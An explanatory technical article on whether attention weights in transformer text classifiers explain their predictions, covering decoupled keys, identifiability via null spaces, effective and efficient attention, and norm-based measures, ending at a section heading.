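# Interpretable attention in transformer text classifiers: decoupled keys, accuracy benchmarks and tests of explanation

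## How a transformer classifies text, and what its attention is asked to explain

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, a topic for a news article, or a type of study for a medical abstract. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that rely on an operation called attention. For each position in a text, attention computes a non-negative weight for every word, with the weights summing to one, and uses these attention weights to average information from the whole text into a new representation of that position. Because each weight belongs to a particular word, people often use the weights to explain the label, assuming that the words with large weights determined it.

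Researchers have disputed that assumption since 2019, and some have responded by changing the architecture. In a standard transformer, key and value vectors are the same size. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, proposed choosing the two sizes separately, which makes it harder for a different set of attention weights to produce the same output. Their classifier had a single transformer layer, small enough to follow from the words to the label.

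### From five words to a label

To classify the review "dull plot but brilliant acting", software first splits it into tokens, the units on which the network operates. Bhardwaj and colleagues use whole lower-case words as tokens, so this review has length d_s = 5. (Other transformers split words into smaller pieces.) Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, of size d_e = 512. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, computed these position vectors from sine and cosine waves, while Bhardwaj and colleagues start them at random and adjust them during training. The result is a matrix with five rows, one per token, and 512 columns.

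An attention unit, or head, multiplies each token's row by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, which the head uses to average the values. To find how much "brilliant" contributes to the new representation of "dull", the head takes the dot product of the query of "dull" and the key of "brilliant", multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. If the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the dot product has variance d_k, and the division brings the variance back to one. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large dot products would leave the network with very small gradients, the signals it learns from.

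The resulting scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns each row of logits into weights by exponentiating every entry and dividing by the row's total. With all queries stacked in a matrix Q and all keys in K, the whole computation is

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k).

Suppose the logits in the row for "dull" are 1, 0, 0, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 1, 1, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 13.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.21 for "dull", 0.56 for "brilliant", and a little under 0.08 for each of the other three words.

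The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, which have size d_v, and then multiplies the average by another learned matrix, the output projection, to bring it back to 512 entries. Projecting the value vectors before averaging them gives the same result, so Bhardwaj and colleagues write T for the matrix of projected value vectors and H = AT for the head's output. The first row of H is 0.21 times the first row of T, plus 0.08 times the second, and so on through the five words.

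| Matrix | What each row holds | Size for the five-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Q and K | one token's query or key | 5 × 64 |
| V | one token's value | 5 × 64 |
| A | the attention weights for one position | 5 × 5 |
| T | one token's value after the output projection | 5 × 512 |
| H | the head's output for one position | 5 × 512 |

A layer has several heads, usually eight in a transformer of this size, each with its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues join the eight averaged values into one vector of 8 × 64 = 512 entries and multiply it by a single 512 × 512 matrix. Cutting that matrix into eight strips of 64 rows, applying one strip to each head and adding the results gives the same result, which is why H can stand for the output of one head even in the standard design.

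After attention, the network adds each position's incoming vector to the summed output of the heads, which is called a residual connection, and rescales the sum. A feed-forward part then transforms each position separately, through one linear layer of 2,048 nodes and another of 512. In the encoder of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the incoming vector is added once more at the end. Finally, a linear classifier computes the label from the vector at the first position, here the position of "dull". The other four output vectors go unused. Training adjusts all the matrices together to reduce errors in the labels, and its objective does not include making the attention weights understandable to a reader.

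The equality d_k = d_v = 64 in this design is a convention. Queries and keys must match in size for their dot product to be defined, but values are used only after the weights are computed and can have any size. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calls d_k = d_v a common choice and gives the language model GPT-3 as an example, with 128 for both. The usual recipe divides the embedding size by the number of heads (512/8 in the small model, 12,288/96 in GPT-3), which keeps the total computation close to that of one full-sized head. When Vaswani and colleagues kept the values at 64 but cut the keys to 32 and then to 16, their English-to-German translation score fell from 25.8 to 25.4 and 25.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Classification may be affected differently, since choosing between "positive" and "negative" may need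 much less from the keys than producing a German sentence does.

### From a row of weights to a heat map

A heat map shows the text of the review with each word shaded in proportion to its weight. The one-layer classifier uses only the first position, so the natural row to display is the first row of A. With the invented numbers above, "brilliant" would be dark, "dull" lighter, and the rest nearly white. A reader would probably conclude that the classifier classified the review as positive because of "brilliant".

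Even in this small network, that conclusion leaves out several parts of the computation. Each of the eight heads has its own first row, and these rows may differ. The residual connection carries the vector of "dull" around the attention step, so that word can affect the label whatever weight it receives. The weight on "brilliant" determines how much of its value vector enters the average, but the picture does not show what that vector contains or what the later layers compute from it.

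Deeper networks loosen the link further. After one layer, the vector at the position of "brilliant" already contains information from the other words, so a dark shade in a later layer marks a position whose vector represents more than the word printed there. The other rows of A also matter, because each layer reads the vectors that the previous layer produced at every position. In practice, people summarise the weights. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, trained the transformer XLNet to sort medical articles by study type, averaged its final-layer weights over the heads, and displayed the average as a shaded background, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. Averaging gives a single picture, but it can hide a head whose weights are very different from the rest.

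### Unique, influential, explanatory

People who show a heat map as an explanation usually rely on three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a head's weights identifiable if no other weights that the head could produce would give the same output H. Chedid's algebra shows how weights can fail to be identifiable. If the head moves an amount δ of weight from one word to another and leaves the other weights unchanged, its output changes by δ times the difference between the two words' value vectors. If "plot" and "acting" had the same value vector, moving weight between them would not change the output, so a heat map with "plot" shaded dark would fit the output just as well as one with "acting" shaded dark.

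Whether changing the weights changes the prediction depends on the whole network, so it cannbe inferred from whether the weights are unique. If a head's weights are unique, any change in them alters H, but the later layers may be insensitive to that particular alteration and leave the label unchanged, as Chedid also points out. If "plot" and "acting" are interchangeable in a head, its weights are not unique, yet moving weight from "brilliant" to "dull" might still change the label.

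Whether the weights help a person understand the prediction has to be tested with people. The classifier might depend heavily on the weight it gives to "but", and a reader who saw "but" highlighted would still not know why the review was classified as positive. Carvallo and colleagues asked five medical experts to classify 200 articles each and rate, from 1 to 5, how helpful the highlighted words were. The ratings were low. For systematic reviews, background shading averaged 2.58 and bars averaged 1.75, although bars are supposed to show quantities more precisely. The same experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on average for every type of article. Five raters in one field is a small sample, and the result may not apply to film reviews, where the important words are easier to spot. Still, it is a reason not to assume that heat maps are useful.

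### Faithful or merely convincing

A helpfulness rating doesn't measure whether the highlighted words influenced the prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction.

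Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a hypothetical system that explains its predictions through heat maps. The system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the maps of content words more convincing, trust those predictions more, and make better decisions. A user study would therefore rate the explanations a success, even though the highlighted tokens don't reflect how the system reached its answers. The example is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausible explanations and correct predictions would improve users' performance in the same way. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation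 that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case for that judge, because a false account could then have legal consequences.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a faithful explanation can also look odd, because a model may solve a problem by a method no person would use. If a classifier relied on the word "but", a faithful heat map would highlight "but", though readers might well prefer a false map that highlighted "brilliant".

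Human ratings can measure an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or its input and recording the effect on the prediction.

### Why the matter is disputed

Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and heat maps became common. Then Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that very different weights often gave almost the same prediction. In their opening example, a negative film review gets the same score whether the weight is on "waste" or on "was". They concluded that highlighting the attended words is misleading, because the two words cannot both be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter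 (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these substitute weights did not come from any trained model, and that attention can offer one explanation among several without being the only one. Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be the only one. Rival sets of weights are a problem for someone who wants the single true account of a prediction rather than a reasonable one, and Wiegreffe and Pinter also say the answer depends on whether one wants a faithful explanation or a plausible one. Both papers leave a gap in the evidence, because they tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and not transformers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, hold that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based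 Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

Bhardwaj and colleagues designed decoupled keys, whose size is chosen independently of the value size, to make attention weights unique or closer to unique. They were concerned that insights drawn from the weights might be misleading if other weights would have worked equally well. This concern is sensible for anyone who wants the single true explanation of a prediction, but it is much smaller on Wiegreffe and Pinter's view. Even unique weights can have little influence on the label or be hard for a person to understand. Bhardwaj and colleagues analysed uniqueness and measured accuracy, but left the effect on explainability to future work.

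## Checking whether a head's attention weights are unique

A head computes one set of attention weights for each text. Those weights are unique if no other set would give the same output H, given the head's matrix T. If several sets would give the same H, they all lead to the same label, because the weights affect the rest of the network only through H.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different sets of attention weights can give the same head output once a text is long enough. The proof borrows an idea from statistics, where a single observation of y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ can't determine both β₁ and β₂, because infinitely many pairs satisfy the equation. In a head, the weights are the unknowns, and a long text has more of them than the output can determine. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability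 and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved that the outputs of stacked single-head attention layers over all possible inputs generally do determine the matrices behind their query-key scores. This doesn't show that the weights in a heat map are unique, because a heat map covers one text, for which each head has only one output.

### A three-word example

Suppose each value vector has a single entry, and the three words of a text have the values T = (0, 1, 2). The head's output at one position is then a weighted average of 0, 1 and 2.

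| Weight on first word | Weight on middle word | Weight on last word | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

A heat map of the first row would show the middle word as the most important of the three, and one of the second row would show it as the least important. The two rows differ by (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), which is 0.2 times (1, −2, 1). Adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights doesn't change the output, because 1×0 − 2×1 + 1×2 = 0, or their total, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The middle value is the average of the other two, so taking weight from the middle word and splitting it equally between its neighbours doesn't change the output.

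### Why long texts leave room for other weights

The proof for a real head starts from the rank of T, the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (The weights in such a sum may be negative.) T is the product of three matrices: the embeddings, of size d_s × d_e; the matrix that turns them into values, of size d_e × d_v; and the output projection, of size d_v × d_e. The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of any factor, so

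rank(T) ≤ min(d_s, d_v).

Each row of T may have 512 entries, but it is computed from a value vector with only 64. So at most 64 rows of T can be linearly independent, however long the text is.

The changes to a row of weights that leave the output the same make up the null space of T, which has dimension d_s − rank(T). Since rank(T) is at most d_v, the null space has at least d_s − d_v dimensions when the text has more than d_v tokens.

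Some of those changes would break the rule that the weights sum to one. In the three-word example, the first word has the value 0, so raising its weight alone raises the total without affecting the output. To exclude such changes, Brunner and colleagues append a column of ones to T and look for changes that give zero in every column of [T, 1]. The extra column raises the rank by at most one, so the null space still has at least d_s − d_v − 1 dimensions. In the example, it shrinks from two dimensions to one, the direction (1, −2, 1).

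The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so every weight starts out above zero, and a small enough step in any direction keeps it there. If a is the row of weights and ã is a direction in the null space of [T, 1], the longest allowed step is

λ_max = the smallest value of aᵢ/|ãᵢ| among the words with ãᵢ < 0.

Moving from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) along (1, −2, 1) lowers only the middle weight, which reaches zero at λ_max = 0.6/2 = 0.3. Each of the infinitely many step sizes between 0 and 0.3 gives another valid row.

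An exception can arise when nearly all the weight is on one word. From (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the longest possible step is 0.005 along (1, −2, 1) and 0.01 the opposite way, so the heat map would hardly change. If the first word had all the weight, no alternative would exist. But if the middle word had all of it, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) would give the same output. Brunner and colleagues' condition for an alternative to such one-hot weights is a null direction with only one negative entry, which means the favoured word's value must be an average of the other words' values.

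Their proof shows that other weights exist, but not how different they are from the original ones. For long texts, the difference can be large. By Carathéodory's theorem from geometry, any weighted average of points in a 64-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most 65 of those points. So if a head spreads its weight over all the words of a 512-word text, some other set of weights gives the same output while ignoring at least 447 of the words. Softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, but mixing in a small amount of the original weights makes every weight positive and leaves the output unchanged. The head's own queries and keys may not be able to produce such weights, and Bhardwaj and colleagues object that small keys rule out many of these alternatives.

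For a head with d_v = 64, the size in BERT, the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied, the counts are as follows.

| Tokens in the text | Highest possible rank of T | Null-space dimensions of T, at least | With row sums kept at one, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| 512 | 64 | 448 | 447 |

At 65 tokens, T always has a null direction, but moving along it may change the total weight, so the weights may still be unique. At 66 tokens or more, alternative weights always exist, apart from the one-hot exception. Texts in common use fall on both sides of this limit. The 408 sentence pairs that Brunner and colleagues took from a paraphrase dataset ranged from 26 to 92 tokens and averaged 58. They also cite question-answering systems that take inputs of 512 tokens and a document translator that takes 1,000.

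The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than the large numbers. A 512-token text has at least 447 dimensions of alternative weights whatever its words are, but a 50-token text has unique weights only if its rows of T are independent, which can't be determined from its length.

### Measuring the rank in a trained model

Anyone with access to the model can check a particular text and head:

1. Run the text through the model and save T, the head's value vectors multiplied by its part of the output projection.
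2. Compute the singular values of T. These non-negative numbers measure how strongly the matrix responds in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and a direction with a singular value of zero has no effect on the output.
3. Choose a threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. Computers round their results, so a true zero usually shows up as a very small positive number.
4. Count the singular values above the threshold. The count is the numerical rank, and d_s minus the count is the dimension of the null space.

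Appending the column of ones before computing the singular values accounts for the row sums. Naim and Asher show that the weights are unique if the rank of this enlarged matrix equals d_s. For T = (0, 1, 2), the enlarged matrix has singular values of about 2.68 and 0.92. Its rank is 2, one less than the number of words, which agrees with the single direction found by hand.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the rank of T, without the extra column, in a one-layer classifier trained on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each length, they sampled 100 reviews with at least that many tokens, cut them to that length, and saved T from the first head. The numerical rank equalled the number of tokens up to 64 and then stayed at 64, so each further token added one dimension to the null space. At every length, this is the highest rank the theory allows. However, they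 measured only one head of a small model on one kind of text.

The result also depends on the threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues multiplied the largest singular value by the floating-point precision, about 0.00000012, and by the larger of d_s and d_e. With d_e = 512 and no more than 512 tokens, the threshold is about 0.00006 of the largest singular value. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) used a relative tolerance of 0.001, about sixteen times as high.

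A two-word text with the values 1.000 and 1.001 would fall between the two thresholds. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 1.0001, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 1.0009. The weights are unique in exact arithmetic, but the smaller singular value of the enlarged matrix is only about 0.00025 of the larger one, so they count as unique under a threshold of 0.00006 and non-unique under one of 0.001. The higher threshold seems better for anyone relying on a heat map, since the choice between the two maps would matter only if the network were sensitive to a difference of 0.0008. Naim and Asher likewise ask for uniqueness only up to a certain numerical precision, and regard large variations in the weights as more damaging to an explanation than small ones.

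Nearly flat directions can also come from the learned matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measured the effective rank of these matrices in GPT2-small, a language model whose heads also have size 64. Effective rank equals 64 if all the singular values are the same and approaches 1 if one dominates. The average was fairly close to 64, but some heads had noticeably lower values, particularly in the output projection, which is one of the factors of T. In those heads, some changes to the attention weights might barely affect the output even if no word in the text were repeated.

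### Repeated and similar words

Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that T has the highest rank its size allows. If it doesn't, their result for long texts still holds, because a lower rank makes the null space larger. But a text with fewer tokens than d_v may then not have unique weights.

Repeating a word is the simplest way to make the weights non-unique. If both copies of "very" in "very very dull" have the same value vector, they are interchangeable, like "plot" and "acting" in the earlier example, so the weights are not unique even though there are only three tokens and d_v is 64. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' classifier, the copies would normally have different value vectors because their position vectors differ. Many newer models use position only to compute the query-key scores, through methods such as RoPE and ALiBi, so the copies have identical value vectors in the first layer.

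*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) compared natural text with inputs made of repeated tokens in two such models, Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. With repeated tokens, the copies' representations became indistinguishable. Deeper layers don't help, since averaging identical vectors gives the same vector. In ordinary text, copies of a token have different neighbours, so attention can make their vectors different after the first layer.

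Súkeník and colleagues measured how often the assumption holds in practice. They computed the ranks of the value vectors in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma on stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia articles and Python code, using texts with as many tokens as a value vector has entries. The ranks were very high in the middle layers. The only outliers came from GPT-2 on Python code, where many tokens repeat. Llama's and Gemma's ranks stayed high on the same samples. Based on the position methods alone, one would expect the opposite, because GPT-2 adds position vectors to its embeddings and the other two models use RoPE. Copies of a token must have identical values in Llama's first layer, so its high ranks on repetitive text presumably come from later layers, where context has made the copies differ. Measuring the rank in the layer whose weights are shown is therefore safer than inferring it from the model's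 design.

A head's attention weights may not be unique even when no words in the text are identical. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that words that occur together tend to have related meanings, which a network represents as related vectors. The longer the text, the more likely it is that some token's vector is a combination of the others.

How much this matters to a reader depends on which words are involved. With two copies of "very", the output doesn't determine how the weight is divided between them. If there is no other dependence, their combined weight is still unique, and a heat map could show that instead. Naim and Asher similarly allow that in text classification it may be harmless for different weights to lead to the same prediction, because a review may contain several passages that would each justify a favourable label. The ambiguity is more serious when the highlight could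 move between words with different meanings, as in the three-word example.

The rank alone can't distinguish these cases, but the same calculation can give the null directions. A direction with 1 on one copy of "very", −1 on the other and 0 elsewhere is harmless. If the large entries fall on "brilliant" and "dull", the same output is consistent with heat maps that disagree about which word received more attention. Brunner and colleagues use the null directions to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the result effective attention.

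## Removing the part of attention that does not affect the output

Effective attention leaves the classifier as it is and changes only the numbers in the heat map. Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into two perpendicular parts. One part, A∥, lies in the null space of T, so multiplying it by T gives zero. The other part, A⊥, is the effective attention, and it produces the head's whole output:

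H = AT = (A⊥ + A∥)T = A⊥T.

### Computing effective attention

In the three-word text with T = (0, 1, 2), the null space of T includes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, −1), and the only direction perpendicular to both is (0, 1, 2). The projection of a row of weights onto this direction is (0, 1, 2) multiplied by the row's output and divided by 0² + 1² + 2² = 5. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both have an output of 1, so they have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4).

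For a real head, Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, use singular value decomposition, which factors the value matrix as V = UΣWᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, and Σ holds the singular values. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the full decomposition, so that U has as many columns as the text has tokens.
2. Select the columns of U with a singular value of zero, along with any columns left over because the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries. These columns span the null space.
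3. For each row of A, take its dot product with each selected column, multiply the column by the result, and add up the products. The sum is the part of the row that lies in the null space.
4. Subtract that part from the row.

Using V instead of T makes no difference as long as the output projection has full rank, because the two matrices then have the same null space. The method adds a moderate amount of computation. Each of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT needs its own decomposition, and Sun and Marasović found that evaluation took about twice as long.

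A shorter formula shows what effective attention contains. Every matrix T has a pseudo-inverse T⁺, which does the work of an inverse as far as possible when no true inverse exists. The product TT⁺ projects a row of weights onto the directions perpendicular to the null space, so

A⊥ = ATT⁺ = HT⁺.

In the example, T⁺ = (0, 0.2, 0.4) and H = 1. The last expression doesn't contain A, so anyone with the head's output and values can compute the effective attention without seeing the weights. Effective attention is therefore unique, but it also carries no information about the head beyond its output and values.

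Effective attention on the three-word text is proportional to (0, 1, 2) whatever weights the head assigns. If the head puts 0.98 of its weight on the first word and 0.01 on each of the others, the output is 0.03 and the effective attention is (0, 0.006, 0.012). A heat map scaled to its darkest word would look the same as before, with the last word darkest and the first word white, although the first word received nearly all the attention.

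Effective attention is the row of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all rows that give the same output. Other rules would also pick out a single row, and the head's computation gives no reason to prefer this one. The rule does treat repeated words sensibly. If two copies of "very" have the same value vector and weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the value vectors are otherwise linearly independent, each copy gets an effective weight of 0.2 and their total stays at 0.4.

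### What it changes in BERT

For texts with fewer than 64 tokens, Brunner and colleagues found a correlation of 1 between effective and raw attention in BERT. The correlation fell steadily in longer texts, up to 128 tokens, the maximum in their Wikipedia samples. Some of this fall follows from the dimensions of T. At 128 tokens, T has at most 64 independent rows, so even a vector in a random direction would lose at least half of its squared length on average when the null-space part is removed. The correlation therefore shows that the null space matters in texts of ordinary length, but not that the part removed was misleading.

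BERT adds a classification token to the start of every input, from which it computes the label, and a separator token after each sentence. In the middle layers, raw attention has a large peak on the separators, which disappears in the effective attention. A peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12 disappears too. Brunner and colleagues also examined one head on one passage about the children of military families. In the effective attention, the weight on both kinds of added token vanished, and the largest weight off the diagonal linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away that referred to the same children. They warned against generalising from one example.

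Sun and Marasović tested the idea on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. SST-2 is sentiment classification of single sentences. The other four use pairs of texts, and the model judges whether one text supports the other (RTE), whether one answers the other (QNLI), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), or how similar they are (STS-B). They trained BERT on each task with ordinary attention and replaced it with effective attention at test time, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

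To compare the two, they sorted maps of the attention weights by visual pattern. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues had labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them for *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). The classifier had an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, of 0.86. Vertical stripes mean that many positions attend to the same token, usually a separator or classification token. Diagonals mean attention to neighbouring words, and blocks mean attention spread over one sentence of a pair. Heterogeneous maps have no fixed shape, and Kovaleva and colleagues thought they were the most likely to reflect linguistic structure.

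The table gives the percentage of 1,000 maps in each class, with raw attention before the arrow and effective attention after it. The vertical column includes maps that also have a diagonal.

| Task | Vertical | Diagonal only | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 43.1 → 14.3 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 46.7 → 16.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
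| QNLI | 43.1 → 8.5 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 15.4 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| STS-B | 37.3 → 14.2 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

On the four tasks with sentence pairs, vertical patterns became much rarer and block patterns much more common. The raw figures for RTE and QNLI are the same in every class except block, and the QNLI figures add up to 100.3%, more than rounding allows, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. The changes on SST-2 are small. Kovaleva and colleagues reported a heterogeneous share of 32% for MRPC, compared with 39.8% here, so differences of a few points between runs may mean little.

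Sun and Marasović also measured which tokens the classification token attends to in the final layer. With raw attention, the separator was among the top two kinds of token on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it stayed there only on SST-2, and nouns, pronouns and verbs gained. The weight on the classification token hardly changed, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues saw in their single example. In one RTE text, a head that had mostly highlighted the separator now highlighted every mention of "antibiotics".

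These results suggest that much of the raw weight on separators has no effect on the output. They are weaker evidence that effective attention reveals the linguistic features behind a prediction. Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier learned from maps of raw attention, and nobody checked its accuracy on maps of effective attention, which, unlike raw attention, can be negative. Fine-tuning changed the last two layers most under both kinds of attention, so the choice between them does not affect the conclusion about where task-specific learning happens.

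### Padding can create a null space

The changes on short texts are hard to reconcile with the mathematics. If a text has fewer than 64 tokens and its value vectors are independent, the null space is empty and effective attention equals raw attention. *PoWER-BERT* (2020), a paper on making BERT faster, gives a rough idea of text lengths. For each dataset, it found the length that at most 1% of inputs exceed and took the nearest of 64, 128, 256 and 512, which was 64 for both SST-2 and STS-B. Most inputs in these datasets should therefore have identical raw and effective attention, yet the share of block patterns on STS-B rose from 4% to 36%. MRPC has a similar problem because its sentence pairs average only 58 tokens.

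Padding is the likely explanation. Software often adds dummy tokens to short texts so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128, left most other settings at their library's defaults, and defined d_s as the maximum length of the input. *run glue*, a script for training models on the GLUE tasks, pads every input to 128 tokens unless the user changes the setting. If they also padded every input to 128 tokens, V had 128 rows for every text, and its null space had at least 64 dimensions even for a five-word review.

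BERT normally gives padding no weight, so padding doesn't affect the prediction, but it can still change the effective attention. If a text has one token with the value 1, its raw and effective weights are both 1. Adding a padding token with the value 2 and a raw weight of zero leaves the output at 1 but changes the effective attention to (0.2, 0.4), which gives the padding twice as much weight as the original token.

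Anyone computing effective attention should therefore delete the padding rows from V first, so that the calculation doesn't include shifts of weight to padding, which the head can't make. Until someone repeats the GLUE comparison this way, it is unclear how much of the change in the table comes from the texts. Padding doesn't explain why the separator peak vanished in Brunner and colleagues' Wikipedia samples, because most of those texts were well over 64 tokens long. Length doesn't explain why the separator kept its weight on SST-2 either, since it lost weight on STS-B, where the inputs are just as short.

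### Measuring contributions by length

Norm-based analysis addresses a different weakness of raw weights, because a large weight on a very short value vector adds little to the output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiply each weight by the corresponding row of T and measure the norm (length) of the resulting vector, which requires no decomposition.

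Kobayashi and colleagues applied this method to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens. Separators, classification tokens and punctuation had large weights but contributed little, because their value vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for classification tokens, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. They take this as support for an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. Common words in general had shorter vectors, although their weights were almost unrelated to their frequency.

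Both methods thus reduce the importance of the separator, but they give different results for the classification token, which keeps its effective weight in Sun and Marasović's results. The two studies used different texts and models, and Kobayashi and colleagues didn't fine-tune BERT for a task. The two measures can also differ on the same head. If a token's row of T is very short but linearly independent of the other rows, no null direction involves that token, so its effective weight equals its raw weight while its norm is close to zero.

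The two methods also leave different patterns once the stripes are gone. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) sorted norm-weighted maps into the same five classes, after labelling 600 more maps to train the classifier. Diagonal patterns became more common, as they did with effective attention. Block patterns became rarer, whereas effective attention had made them far more common on four tasks out of five.

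Norms don't make the explanation unique either. In the three-word text, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give norms of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The output is the same, but the most important word changes from the second to the third. Norms also ignore cancellation. If two words have the values 1 and −1 and weights of 0.5, each has a norm of 0.5 although together they add nothing to the output. Norms do measure the size of each weighted value, whereas effective attention keeps a direction in full if its singular value is just above the threshold and removes it if the singular value is just below, however little either direction affects the output.

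### Efficient attention

Effective weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. Brunner and colleagues accepted this and thought the signs might be informative. Naim and Asher consider it a serious defect, because people find mixtures easiest to interpret when the weights are probabilities. Their efficient attention removes only the part of the weights that lies in the null space of [T, 1], so each row still sums to one.

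In the three-word text, removing the direction (1, −2, 1) from either (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) leaves a weight of one third on each word. This seems to represent two sets of weights with the same output more fairly than (0, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the first word no weight only because that word's value happens to be zero.

Naim and Asher ran three experiments on four datasets: IMDB, the SST film-review sentences, world and business news from AG News, and baseball and hockey posts from 20 Newsgroups. They used Wiegreffe and Pinter's models, whose encoders are recurrent or simple feed-forward networks, not transformers. They expect the results to apply to transformers too. The algebra does, but the measurements may not.

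They first checked that efficient weights give the same predictions as the original weights. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of predictions, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, ranged from 0.0016 on IMDB to 0.0051 on 20 Newsgroups. The root-mean-square difference was 0.02 or 0.03. Because AT doesn't change, both measures would be zero in exact arithmetic. The experiment therefore tests the software more than the theory, and differences of 0.02 seem large for rounding alone.

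Next, they took adversarial weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter's method trains to differ from the original weights while keeping the predictions similar, and compared the efficient versions of both. The mean Wasserstein distances were between 0.0047 and 0.0288, which Naim and Asher call negligible. The differences look larger on another measure in their appendix, which divides the distance between two matrices by the sum of their sizes and runs from 0 to 1. On this scale, the efficient weights differed by 0.15 on AG News, 0.29 on SST, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. These differences are not surprising, because the theory guarantees equal efficient weights only when the head's output is the same, and two different outputs can lead to nearly the same prediction.

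In the last experiment, Naim and Asher replaced A with 1 − A. This changed the efficient weights by a mean distance of 0.88 to 0.98 and the predictions by 0.06 to 0.18. They conclude that different efficient weights produce different predictions, but 1 − A is not a set of attention weights, because each row sums to n − 1 for a text of n words. For example, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0.8), which sums to 2. The projection preserves these sums, so the average efficient weight is 1/n before the change and 1 − 1/n after it, whatever the head attended to. These averages differ by 0.9 for 20 words and 0.98 for 100, about as much as the reported distances. The later layers also receive an input that is usually much larger than any weighted average of the rows of T, so it would be strange if the predictions stayed the same. Comparing two valid sets of weights would have been a better test.

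### Efficient weights can be negative

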